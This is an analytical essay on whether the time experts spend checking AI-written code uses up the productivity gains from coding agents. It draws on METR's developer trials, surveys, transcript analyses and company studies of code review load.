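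Wei's example is less convincing than Cook's. Opening the site and posting a photograph shows that it works for one person at one time. It doesn't show that strangers can't see photographs marked as private, or that the site can handle a million visitors. One multiplication shows whether the answer to Cook's problem is right, whereas "working properly" covers many requirements, some of which nobody has written down.

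AI safety researchers have argued about this at length, because they want to know whether people could safely hand over difficult work to AI systems. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, John Wentworth writes that he and another researcher, Paul Christiano, see the world very differently, in large part because they disagree about how easy it is to verify solutions. As Wentworth understands him, Christiano thinks it is generally easy, which Wentworth says would make delegation viable "in some deep, general sense". Wentworth doesn't think it is generally easy.

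A standard counterexample from computer science shows that it can be easier to produce something with a certain property than to check whether a given thing has it. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, such as one that only prints "hello". But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop.

Ordinary programming has a milder version of the same problem. A programmer writing her own code can keep to constructions she knows are safe, but when she checks somebody else's code she has to consider anything it might do. Often the hard part is knowing what to look for, and a checker who doesn't know won't realise she has missed it. Mathematicians under no time pressure accepted Alfred Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw in 1890. Formal verification, in which software proves that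 a program meets an exact specification, may not help much, because writing the specification can be as much work as writing the program.

The optimists have a good reply, that a programmer doesn't have to accept code she can't follow. If she asks for a program that stops, and gets one so convoluted that she can't tell whether it does, she can send it back and ask for one that obviously stops. She can also get help finding bugs. Jan Leike, in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, agrees that people are bad at finding subtle bugs in a large codebase. But he says that if a second AI points to a possible bug, deciding whether it is real is much easier than finding it would have been.

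Leike's point is sound for each bug the AI reports, but it doesn't help the reviewer decide when to stop. After she has confirmed and fixed ten bugs, she may have no idea whether there is an eleventh, and she wanted to establish that the code had none.

But the sceptics set the standard too high for judging whether AI-written code saves time. Handwritten code has undiscovered bugs too, and programmers don't prove it free of bugs before they submit it. An expert who checks an agent's code usually needs to be confident only that it is no worse than what she or a colleague would have written. Checking also doesn't have to be as quick as multiplying two primes. In the earlier example of a 120-minute task, she saves time as long as checking takes less than 87 minutes.

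Sending code back takes time, but often less than struggling with it. An obscure change might take an hour to check. If the programmer instead gives up on it after 10 minutes, spends 5 minutes asking for a plainer version and checks that in 20, she spends 35 minutes in total. If the agent needed three or four attempts, sending the code back would take longer than checking the original.

So neither side's general rule holds for all code. A programmer can check a program with little effort if it only has to give the right answers on inputs she can list. But checking that a program never reveals a password, whatever anyone types into it, may take her as much thought as writing the program.

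### The author saves time and the reviewer pays

Osmani thinks that code review used to work because senior engineers happened to be able to read code faster than junior ones could write it. That is no longer true, because agents can produce a thousand lines in less time than a person takes to read a paragraph. The author of a change does save time, but a colleague still has to review the code. In an earlier essay, *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*, Osmani (2026) wrote that authors who submit a pull request without evidence that it works are "just moving work downstream".

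Reviewing code can also take more work when an agent wrote it. A human author can explain what she was trying to do and which alternatives she rejected. Agents weigh alternatives too, but Osmani notes that their reasoning is rarely kept with the code. The reviewer then has to reconstruct the purpose of the change before he can judge whether the code achieves it. Osmani quotes a developer who said that reviewing an agent's pull request made them "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code".

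Suppose the author in the earlier example skips her 30-minute check and sends the code straight to a colleague. He needs 60 extra minutes to find the faults she would have found, because he doesn't know the task as well, and she then repairs them as before. Her own saving rises from 57 minutes to 87, but the team saves only 27 minutes. The team would have saved 42 minutes if she had done the check and her colleague had needed only 15 extra minutes. A manager who looked only at the author's hours would conclude that skipping the check was an improvement.

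Sometimes reviewers refuse to check the code at all. Osmani describes how the maintainers of the programming language OCaml rejected a 13,000-line AI-generated pull request. Nobody had time to review that much code, even if it was good, and the maintainers found AI-generated code more tiring to review than human code. The project gained nothing from whatever time the contributor saved in writing it.

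Osmani describes about four times the code for a tenth more delivered value, and attributes the gap to review. Both figures come from GitClear, a company that analyses code, but they are from different comparisons, and neither measures review work. GitClear found that people who used AI every day produced about four times as much as people who didn't use it, but only about 12% more than they themselves had produced a year earlier. If the daily users were already far more productive than their colleagues, as GitClear's Bill Harding partly suspects, then AI caused much less than a fourfold increase, and the gap Osmani wants to explain is smaller.

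Osmani does not think using AI is a mistake either. He writes that he now ships things he would not have attempted a year ago, and uses AI to sort incoming pull requests by risk. He also thinks the extra work for reviewers is avoidable. Agents could keep a log of their decisions. Authors could state what a change is for, show that it works, say how risky it is and which parts an AI wrote, and name one or two things they want a person to look at. This returns the work to the author, who can usually do it with less effort.

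Someone who works alone has no reviewer to pass the work to. Osmani's example is Kun Chen, a former Meta engineer who submits around 40 pull requests a day and has largely stopped reviewing code. Chen writes detailed plans before the agents start, and an automated system checks their output. In the formula, much of his time has moved from checking to prompting. Osmani warns that the same routine would cause serious trouble in a large team with an old codebase and many users.

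### What 3,100 documents about code review contain

Osmani is one experienced engineer with strong opinions. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, tried to find out what programmers in general believe. They collected 38,709 web articles and Reddit threads, filtered out the irrelevant ones, and drew a sample of 3,100 from 2025 and 2026. An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled the points people made and attached a quotation to each label. To avoid a slant, the researchers gave it three sets of instructions, one neutral, one focused on harm from AI and one focused on benefits. They then turned the labels, largely by hand, into a theory with 26 factors and 67 causal links.

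Programmers usually begin their account with the volume of code. Agents produce more than reviewers can read carefully, so reviewers either skim or spend more of their week reviewing. Skimming lets faults through, and reviewers who skim learn less about the codebase, which makes the next change harder to judge. Spending more time on review avoids this, but many people find it draining, and it leaves them less time to write code and keep up their skills. Code without an explanation of its purpose makes reviewers slower and less accurate, even when they try hard.

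This complicates the claim that the burden falls on reviewers, because they can either spend more hours checking or check less carefully. If they skim, the team's timesheets will show a saving, but the faults they miss will turn up later.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that whether AI's effect on a team is good or bad depends on how expert the team's reviewers are and how it organises review, rather than on the AI itself. For example, programmers disagree about whether formal review rules make changes wait longer. The researchers suggest that both sides are right, because requiring human approval for every change adds delay, while requiring it only for important changes can reduce delay.

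All this evidence is about what programmers think, which may differ from what happens to them. People who post about AI online are often enthusiasts, vendors or people with a grievance, and some of the posts may be AI-written. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge these problems and offer their theory for others to test.

They also looked at pull requests on GitHub, the main site for open-source code. Among merged pull requests from agents, the share with no human review fell from over half in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, roughly the same as for human pull requests. That similarity can mislead, because in 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had set the agent to work. The comparable figure for human pull requests was 21.5%.

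Whether agents' code gets more or less independent review than human code depends on whether that developer counts as an independent reviewer. If she counts as the author, as she would in most companies, a lot of agent-written code gets no independent review. In those cases she did whatever checking was done and passed none of it on to a colleague.

### Five things to measure

The disagreement is about five questions of fact: how long authors spend checking, what happens to review queues, whether experts detect the errors, whether they keep their skill, and how much machines can check. Few people who hold these views have taken a position on all five, but their arguments imply fairly definite predictions.

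| | Checking uses up the saving | The saving survives | The reviewer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's checking time | Nearly as long as writing the code, especially for experts who write fast | Much shorter than writing, and very short for low-risk changes | Short, because authors leave much of the work to colleagues |
| Review queues | Each review takes longer, because the reviewer also has to work out the solution | Little extra delay if teams match the check to the risk | Longer reviews and longer waits, or more code that nobody reads |
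| Error detection | Good only when experts check slowly | Good, because experts have time and can run the code | Worse as volume grows and reviewers start to skim |
| Skill | Declines, so checking gets slower over the years | Stays adequate, because experts still write some code and learn from checking | Declines among reviewers who skim and authors who stop writing |
| Machine checking | Limited, because people must check the tests and the AI reviewers too | Takes over much of the work, so human time no longer grows with the amount of code | Helps most if authors use it before they submit, but a person still has to judge the purpose |

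No single row is enough to decide between the answers. If researchers find that authors check an agent's code in ten minutes, the code may have been easy to check, or the authors may have left the checking to reviewers. To tell which, the researchers would also have to time the reviewers and count the faults that got through. Long checking times are also hard to interpret, because authors may still be learning to use the tools or may be checking more carefully than they would check their own code.

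Different answers could also be right for different people. Agarwal and colleagues point out that someone who finds that agents have made review faster and someone who finds that agents have turned it into a rubber stamp may agree about the facts.

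## How much of an expert's own time checking takes

Researchers have to observe experts working on code they know well to learn how long they spend checking AI-written code. METR did this in a trial in the first half of 2025. The AI models the developers used are now far out of date, but the trial is the fairest early test of whether AI saves experts time. METR also recorded what the developers were doing moment to moment, which later studies have mostly not done.

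### Sixteen developers on their own projects

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. The developers averaged five years' experience and 1,500 commits on their project, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code. The developers were therefore experts in both programming and the particular codebase.

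Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing, such as bug fixes and new features, and split up any that would take more than about two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. METR then randomly chose whether to allow AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

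The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. They reported the time they spent on each one, including any changes they made after a colleague's review, but the figures don't include the reviewer's time. After adjusting for how long the developers had expected each task to take, Becker and colleagues found that tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 2% to 39% longer. The true slowdown could have been very small, but a large time saving would be hard to reconcile with these results.

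Many earlier studies had found gains by counting lines of code or pull requests, and both numbers can rise without anyone getting more done. In this study, the developers defined the tasks before they knew whether they could use AI, so writing more code for the same task did not count as a gain. The result also depended little on the developers' timekeeping. On the tasks with screen recordings, the slowdown was 24% by the times the developers reported and 25% by the length of the recordings.

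Becker and colleagues thought their results were consistent with AI saving a lot of time on small new projects or in unfamiliar code, and said that more reliable AI might speed up even the developers they studied. They did not conclude that AI slows down programmers in general.

### Why the developers thought they were faster

Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut the time their tasks took by 24%. Afterward, they estimated that it had cut the time by 20%. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took them 119 on average, but they thought it had taken about 80. Outside forecasters were even further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine-learning experts 38%.

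The developers misjudged how AI affected the time their tasks took, but they weren't simply bad at estimating. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times, at about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, so they knew which tasks would be long.

One possible reason is that people judge time partly by effort. One developer said working with AI "felt like less effort", and another said he hadn't really thought about some of the problems, although a third noticed no difference. After the study, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor. That might have been sensible even for someone who knew it slowed him down, if he finished the day less tired. But a developer's own sense of how much time AI saves is poor evidence, and most of the evidence from 2026 partly depends on it.

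### Where the time went

Becker and colleagues labelled what developers were doing in 143 hours of screen recordings, to within about ten seconds. They discarded recordings that were broken or disagreed badly with the developer's own figures, which left 74 recordings covering 84 hours. In the 44 recordings where AI was allowed, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output, and about 4% waiting for it.

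So a task that would have taken 100 minutes by hand took 119 with AI, including about 11 minutes of checking. Without the checking, it would still have taken about 108 minutes, or 8% longer than by hand. Without the checking or the waiting, it would have taken about 104. These figures are rough because the recordings cover less than a third of the tasks, but they suggest that checking alone doesn't explain the slowdown.

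The 9% may be too low, because testing and debugging had a separate label. Time a developer spent running the AI's code to see whether it worked may have been counted as testing rather than reviewing. Checking would have to take 16% of the time to account for the whole slowdown, which is possible. Even then, it would come to only 19 minutes on a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, whereas the premise missing from Bainbridge's argument is that checking takes nearly as long as doing the work.

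Three-quarters of the developers said they read every line of AI-generated code, but they accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. When a developer rejects a suggestion, she has spent time prompting, waiting and checking, and she still has the work to do. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding all its changes and solving it by hand. All the developers said they had to modify the code they did accept, and 56% often had to make major changes.

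The AI may also have made them read more than the task required. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, later compared the finished work of the ten developers who had completed tasks both with and without AI allowed. He estimated that they added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when it was allowed. Some of the extra lines may have been useful, such as more tests, but if they were a wordier way of doing the same thing, somebody had to read them for no benefit.

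The trial therefore gives only partial support to the view that checking uses up the time saved. The experts did lose time, but mostly because the AI's output was unreliable. In the net-time formula, repair and redone work contributed more to the loss than checking did. If that is right, a better model could turn the loss into a gain even if the developers checked every line as slowly as before.

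### Why familiar tasks went worse

For roughly the second half of the tasks, the developers said in advance how experienced they were with that type of task and how much they would need to look up. AI slowed them down more on types of task they knew well and on tasks they could do from memory. Becker and colleagues call this evidence moderate, and they had too few tasks to be sure of such comparisons.

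When one developer used Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when a programmer commits or submits a change) for the first time, AI saved him a lot of research. He estimated that the task would have taken three hours longer without it. A developer who had used them for years would have needed no research and would have written the code quickly, so AI could have saved her little time. One participant said that on a specialised part of the code that he maintained himself, "there is no way agent mode can do better than me".

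Experts also know things about their projects that nobody has written down. One developer knew that a strange-looking line had to stay because it was still needed to handle an unusual case in older data. The model had never been given that data, and the developer found it very hard to supply this sort of context in a prompt. An expert can explain everything to the AI, which takes longer than for a task with no history, or explain little and repair the result. For a small fix, either may take longer than writing the code by hand.

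The experts in METR's trial were in nearly the opposite position to Bainbridge's operator, who supervises a controller that does the job better than he could. They had knowledge of the job that the AI lacked, so they could tell when its code was wrong, and they lost time because it was wrong so often.

### A follow-up that developers avoided

In February, METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, which had begun the previous August. By then, more developers were using coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The data covered more than 800 tasks in 143 codebases and came from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial.

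| Developers | Effect of allowing AI on time per task | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the newer intervals include zero, so neither result establishes that AI saved time. METR still thinks it probably did, and that the true saving was larger than these figures.

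The reason is that people had become unwilling to work without AI. More developers than before declined to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks by hand. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty. Another didn't complete any of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some developers.

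Holding back even a few tasks from the experiment can hide most of the saving. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI shortens eight of them by 5% and the other two by 80%. This saves 20% of her time across all ten. If she leaves those two out of the experiment, METR measures a saving of 5%.

But her reluctance doesn't prove that the hidden saving is real. The developers in the first trial also believed that AI was speeding them up, and they were wrong. Some of the people who refused to work by hand may have been trying to avoid effort rather than save time. Ordinary misjudgement could hardly account for all of the claimed difference between two hours and twenty, but that claim is one person's account of the tasks he chose to avoid.

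Agents also made time harder to record. Developers often worked on something unrelated while an agent ran, and some found it hard to say afterwards how long they had spent on the original task. METR reported total times without separating out the time spent checking. The returning developers may have gained because they accepted more of the AI's code, repaired less of it, or stopped reading it so closely.

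In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) re-analysed the data to see whether AI helped more with some tasks than with others. AI cut the time tasks took by 6% overall, by 12% where the developers had predicted it would save at least an hour, and by 5% elsewhere. So the developers may have had some idea of where AI would help, even if they exaggerated how much. The evidence is weak, since TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it seemed to give a bigger difference, and did not estimate the uncertainty.

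TFD also roughly adjusts for the missing tasks and developers. If half the tasks and half the developers were missing, and AI helped them about as much as it helped the most favourable cases in the data, the saving would be about 20%. These assumptions deliberately favour a large saving, though nobody can know how the missing tasks would have gone.

### Threefold gains and changed work

Surveys give much higher figures. Between February and April 2026, METR questioned 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers as well as researchers, academics, students, founders and managers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, which would cut the time taken by two-thirds. But when METR asked in three different ways how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

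The difference arises largely because people with AI do different work. Suppose a developer spends 30 hours of a 40-hour week on work she would have done anyway, which would have taken her 36 hours by hand. In the other 10 hours, she has an agent build dashboards and small tools that would have taken her 100 hours by hand. She has done 136 hours' worth of work in 40, so she can truthfully report that she is 3.4 times as fast. Without AI, though, she would never have built the tools. If they are worth as much to her team as 5 hours of her ordinary work, her week produced the value of 41 hours of ordinary work instead of 40.

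METR's researchers call such jobs "Cadillac tasks", and Kwa lists some of their own, including drawing a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depend on each other and redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. Such tasks also lower the average time spent on checking, because few people would study the code of a dashboard they plan to use twice. A developer who builds many dashboards therefore does less checking per task, but her average is a poor guide to how long she needs to check a change to the payment system.

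METR is cautious about the answers on value as well. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and its own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between felt and measured speed, reported the smallest gains of any group. The answers on speed account for checking only if respondents included it when they thought about how long a task takes with AI, and METR had no way to tell whether they did. The survey also asked how they reviewed AI's work, but METR has not yet analysed those answers.

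### What transcripts and pull requests leave out

Researchers can estimate speedup from the work itself instead of asking people how fast they were. METR did this with 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. An AI model read a condensed version of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful results by hand. METR then divided that estimate by the time the person had actually spent. By this measure, the seven were between about 1.5 and 13 times as fast on this work.

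The researcher calls these figures a soft upper bound on the real productivity gain. The AI judge usually estimated longer times than people who knew the work did, and it was typically off by a factor of two or three. Cadillac tasks, which nobody would have done without AI, also raised the figures. When one staff member went through eight pull requests, three and a half were Cadillac tasks, and these made up about 47% of the estimated time.

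The method is particularly bad at measuring time spent checking. It divides the day into ten-minute windows and counts a window as working time only if the person typed a message to the agent in it. Suppose a developer types messages in three windows and then spends an hour reading the code without typing anything. The method counts 30 minutes instead of 90. If the task would have taken four hours by hand, she appears to have worked 8 times as fast rather than 2.7. The longer she spends reading carefully without typing, the more the method overstates her speed. It can also understate her speed, because a message that takes five seconds to type counts as ten minutes.

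This method treats failed work better. The judge gives the AI no credit for work the person rejected, but the time she spent on it still counts against the AI. If METR had used this method in 2025, it would have counted at least part of the hour the developer lost before he threw away the AI's changes.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, applied a similar method to the public code of OpenAI's Codex. Three AI models estimated how long each merged pull request would have taken an experienced engineer by hand, and Epoch AI added up the estimates for each of 41 core contributors on each day. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of these daily totals exceeded 24 hours. The share had been 2% a year earlier and had dropped below 1% in between.

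Nobody can do more than 24 hours' work by hand in a day, so on those days the engineers were almost certainly producing code faster than they could have written it. But Epoch AI did not measure how long they worked, so its figures can't be used to calculate the time saved. It also told the AI models to include in their estimates the time an engineer would need to verify the change by hand. If a contributor merged a change without looking at it, the estimate would still include the hours that careful checking would have taken, and those hours would wrongly count as time saved. Like METR, Epoch AI treats its estimate as an upper bound, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

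Kwa thinks a large gain remains even after allowing for wordy and barely useful code. He estimates from the amount of code Anthropic's staff merge that coding agents have made its researchers about 2.5 times as productive, although some of his colleagues disagree. He adds that if AI speeds up coding enough, researchers will no longer have time to read any of the code.

None of these 2026 studies measured how long checking takes. METR's 9% from early 2025 is a direct measurement, but it comes from people who prompted an AI for help with two-hour tasks, and many developers now give agents much longer tasks.

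### Longer tasks

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026), the company's agents are finishing more of the work its researchers delegate. In October they completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without any help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

These rates determine how long a researcher can spend checking and still save time. Suppose she checks every result and redoes the whole task if the agent has failed. On a three-hour task in March, the agent saved her an average of 41 minutes (23% of 180) before checking, so she lost time if checking took longer than that. In October the limit was 83 minutes. For a six-hour task, it rose from 47 minutes to 126. The limit is higher for the longer task, even though the agent fails at it more often, because each success saves her twice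 as much work.

These limits leave out the time she spends prompting, and they are too strict if she can use part of a failed attempt. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the researchers changed which tasks they delegated, so the rates may overstate how much the agents improved. The rates also vary with the kind of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates as 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs models for users.

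METR also tests AI models on tasks of different lengths. In early 2025, during its first developer trial, the best models succeeded about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues have since added tasks that would take people far longer than METR's original ones (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some of the models' abilities are still improving exponentially.

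Whether this helps depends on how checking time grows with the size of the task. Suppose each part of a program takes one hour to write by hand. The table compares three invented cases and shows in brackets the checking time as a percentage of the time needed to do the work by hand.

| Time by hand | One 30-minute trial of the finished program is enough | She reads all the code: 10 minutes, plus 15 per part | She checks how parts affect each other: 5 minutes per part, plus 2 per pair |
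|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes (50%) | 25 minutes (42%) | 5 minutes (8%) |
| 10 hours | 30 minutes (5%) | 160 minutes (27%) | 140 minutes (23%) |
| 40 hours | 30 minutes (1%) | 610 minutes (25%) | 1,760 minutes (73%) |

If an expert can judge the finished program by trying it out, then on long tasks checking takes an almost negligible share of the time she would have spent writing the code herself. If she has to read all the code, that share falls a little as tasks get longer and then hardly changes. If any part of the program can break any other, checking time grows faster than writing time, and on a big enough task it would use up the whole saving. A tool that converts files from one format to another is probably close to the first case, while a change to how a banking system handles simultaneous payments is closer to the last.

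There is little evidence about which case is typical. In TFD's re-analysis, AI saved a larger share of the time on tasks where developers had expected to save at least an hour. That group contained none of the shortest tasks, because a developer can't expect to save an hour on a half-hour task. This is weak evidence that AI saves a larger share of the time on longer tasks, but the tasks in that group may also have suited AI for other reasons.

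The progress METR found is clearest on tasks that a computer can score automatically, so it mainly shows what agents can do when no person has to spend time checking. A developer who delegates a long task without automatic scoring has to check the result herself. Results are also weaker where success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful.

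Developers are delegating longer tasks anyway. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports a nearly tenfold rise in the first half of 2026 in the share of individual Codex users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week.

OpenAI's own researchers use agents much more. The Rundown AI reports that their agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, or about 46 hours. Much of that time may have been spent waiting for experiments, which produces nothing to read. But a researcher who spent eight hours only checking would have about ten minutes per hour of agent time.

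## What happens to the saving when colleagues must review the code

A developer can choose to check her own agent's code lightly, but on most teams a colleague still has to approve it. When everyone on a team starts producing more changes, reviewers have to spend more time reviewing, give each change less attention, or let changes pile up. Large studies published in 2026 found all three, in different combinations. None of the researchers timed reviewers as they read, so they know much more about how long changes waited than about how many hours people spent reviewing them.

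### Delays and hours of work

A junior engineer told the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton, who were researching *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), that only one senior colleague could approve changes on the project and got to the junior's work about once a week. The story appears in *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written Pipeline Mag article about their research. A change that takes the senior engineer 30 minutes to read may reach users a week late, but the review uses only those 30 minutes of working time.

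Delays can also grow much faster than the work that causes them. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, changes arrive at random and one person deals with them in turn. The average wait is the average review time multiplied by u/(1 − u), where u is the share of the reviewer's available time spent on reviews. If reviews average 30 minutes and take up 80% of her time, a change waits two hours on average. If authors then send 10% more changes, each taking no longer to review, she is busy 88% of the time and the average wait rises by 83%, to 3 hours 40 minutes.

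Once reviews need more time than the reviewer has, the queue keeps growing until the team adds reviewers, submits less code, or reviews less carefully. So a team whose authors suddenly double their output has to change how it reviews rather than just accept longer waits.

Waiting for review does add some work. An author who gets comments a week later has to remember what she was doing, and if colleagues have changed the same lines in the meantime, she has to reconcile the two versions. But this extra work usually takes up a small fraction of the delay, so anyone who reads "reviews take 50% longer" as "reviewers work 50% more" will badly overestimate how much of the saving review uses up.

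### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for unlimited use of the AI coding tools Cursor and Claude Code, and gave researchers its records on condition of anonymity. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

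The company reached its goal in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025. Some of that rise might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they began using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. On their preferred estimate, AI raised a developer's output by about 12% at the start and by 46% at the level of use reached in April 2026.

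The 46% is uncertain. The growth after the initial jump is only an association, and developers who were getting a lot done for other reasons would also have used AI more. Two stricter methods, which compared adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, put the average effect at 14% and 18%, and neither result was clearly different from zero. It is plausible, as He and colleagues argue, that these methods understate an effect that grows over time, but the true figure could be well below a doubling.

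People don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces, though a target based on pull requests also gives them a reason to. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. But the number of files in each one hardly changed, so some of the extra lines may just be wordier code.

The records also allow a rough estimate of working time. The average developer was active on 14.1 days a month before the goal was set and 15.2 days in April 2026, and the time between the first and last recorded activity of the day grew from 4.7 hours to 5.6. Multiplying days by hours and dividing by the number of pull requests gives about 3.1 hours per pull request before and 1.9 hours after, a fall of nearly 40%. Activity includes both writing code and reviewing colleagues' code, so at this company the extra reviewing did not use up the time saved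 in writing. The estimate is crude because the time between first and last activity isn't the same as hours worked, and it doesn't account for any change in the value of the average pull request.

The gain was much larger in newer repositories (separately stored codebases). Adopting AI raised output by 44% in those created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though He and colleagues could not distinguish the smaller increase from zero. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not fully explain the difference. Still, the pattern fits METR's first trial, in which developers lost time on large, mature projects they knew thoroughly.

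Seniority made less difference. Output rose by 42% for senior engineers, 39% for staff engineers (the next rank up) and 27% for those in the lowest rank, but the differences between these groups were not statistically significant. The expertise that matters most for checking is knowledge of the particular repository. A senior title doesn't guarantee that knowledge, so these figures can't show what happens to engineers who have it.

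### Where the extra pull requests went

The number of pull requests at the company grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing grew to only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. Human reviewers looked at 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and commented on 21%, down from 39%. An AI system reviewed 84%, up from 19%.

When the total is growing, a percentage can fall even as the number of pull requests it represents rises. The table therefore converts the percentages to counts, using 100 pull requests before the change and the roughly 310 that replaced them.

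| Human review | Before, out of 100 | April 2026, out of 310 |
|---|---|---|
| Review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Silent approval | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |

People were commenting on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, so careful review continued. But the number of pull requests that nobody reviewed had risen ninefold, and the number approved without comment had nearly tripled. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

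These counts don't measure how many hours the reviewers spent. A silent approval may follow twenty minutes of careful reading or a glance at the title. As an invented example, if commented reviews took 40 minutes and silent approvals 5, the company's total reviewing time would have risen by 84%, while the average time per pull request would have fallen from 18 minutes to 11.

The company did not get faster at reviewing the changes that got a real reading. He and colleagues measured the time from first saved change to merging for pull requests with commented reviews. The slowest tenth took at least 63 hours before the rush, at least about 114 hours at the peak, and still at least about 73 hours in 2026. For all merged pull requests, the same threshold peaked near 66 hours in 2025 and then fell because more and more of them bypassed the slow queue.

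AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. They also drew about 9% more human comments but went through no more rounds of revision. This is some evidence that reviewers found them harder to review, but much weaker evidence for the premise that reviewers have to work out the whole solution again. The 20% is elapsed time, not time spent reviewing, and if reviewers had to redo the author's thinking on every change, comments would probably rise by more than 9%.

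### Did more faults get through?

Reverts, which are changes that cancel earlier ones, became a slightly smaller share of all pull requests. At April 2026 rates of AI use, reverts per developer grew to 1.4 times their earlier level, while all pull requests grew to 1.8 times. If lighter review had let in more bad code, the share of reverts should have risen.

He and colleagues also checked whether authors had to repair their AI-written changes soon after merging them. Within a week of merging one, authors were about 5 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging their other changes. They were also about 5 points more likely to open a new feature there, which suggests they were simply busier.

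That is reassuring about sudden, obvious damage but less so about faults that take months to surface. The researchers had no records of outages, security problems or customers' complaints. Reverts may also have become a worse measure of faults, because a team has less reason to withdraw a whole change when an agent can write a repair in minutes. Bug fixes per developer grew to 2.6 times their earlier level, while new features grew to 2.1 times. The records don't show whether the extra fixes dealt with old bugs or new ones.

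In the earlier example of a 120-minute task, a rise of 3.5 percentage points in the chance of a serious missed fault eliminated the team's remaining saving. A rise of that size might not show up in these figures if most of the faults led to a bug fix several weeks later instead of a revert.

### Slower reviews at 655 companies

Chen and Stratton studied many more companies, using data from Jellyfish, a firm whose platform tracks what engineering teams do. The data include GitHub activity, calendar events, and tasks in Jira, a program for assigning work and recording when it is finished. Companies adopted AI agents at different times, often because security approval and pilot projects took longer at some than at others. Chen and Stratton could therefore compare early adopters with companies that adopted later or not at all.

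Their figures have changed as they added data. The August 2026 version covered 718 companies up to March. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) describes the 14 November version, which covers 720,542 engineers at 655 companies up to August.

| Change after companies adopted agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
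| Time in review | +49% | +56.1% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |
| Finished tasks in Jira | No significant change | +13.7%, borderline |

The August figures for review time and comments come from Pipeline Mag's account, and the two versions may define time in review differently. The larger effects in November could reflect better agents, but the set of companies also changed. In August, Chen and Stratton could rule out an increase of more than 12% in finished tasks. They also found no sign that the tasks had become bigger, which would have hidden a real gain.

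In the November version, a pull request waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer to start, and the review then took 58.5% longer. Even the review time may include hours when the reviewer was doing something else, because the platform records events such as comments and approvals, not time spent reading.

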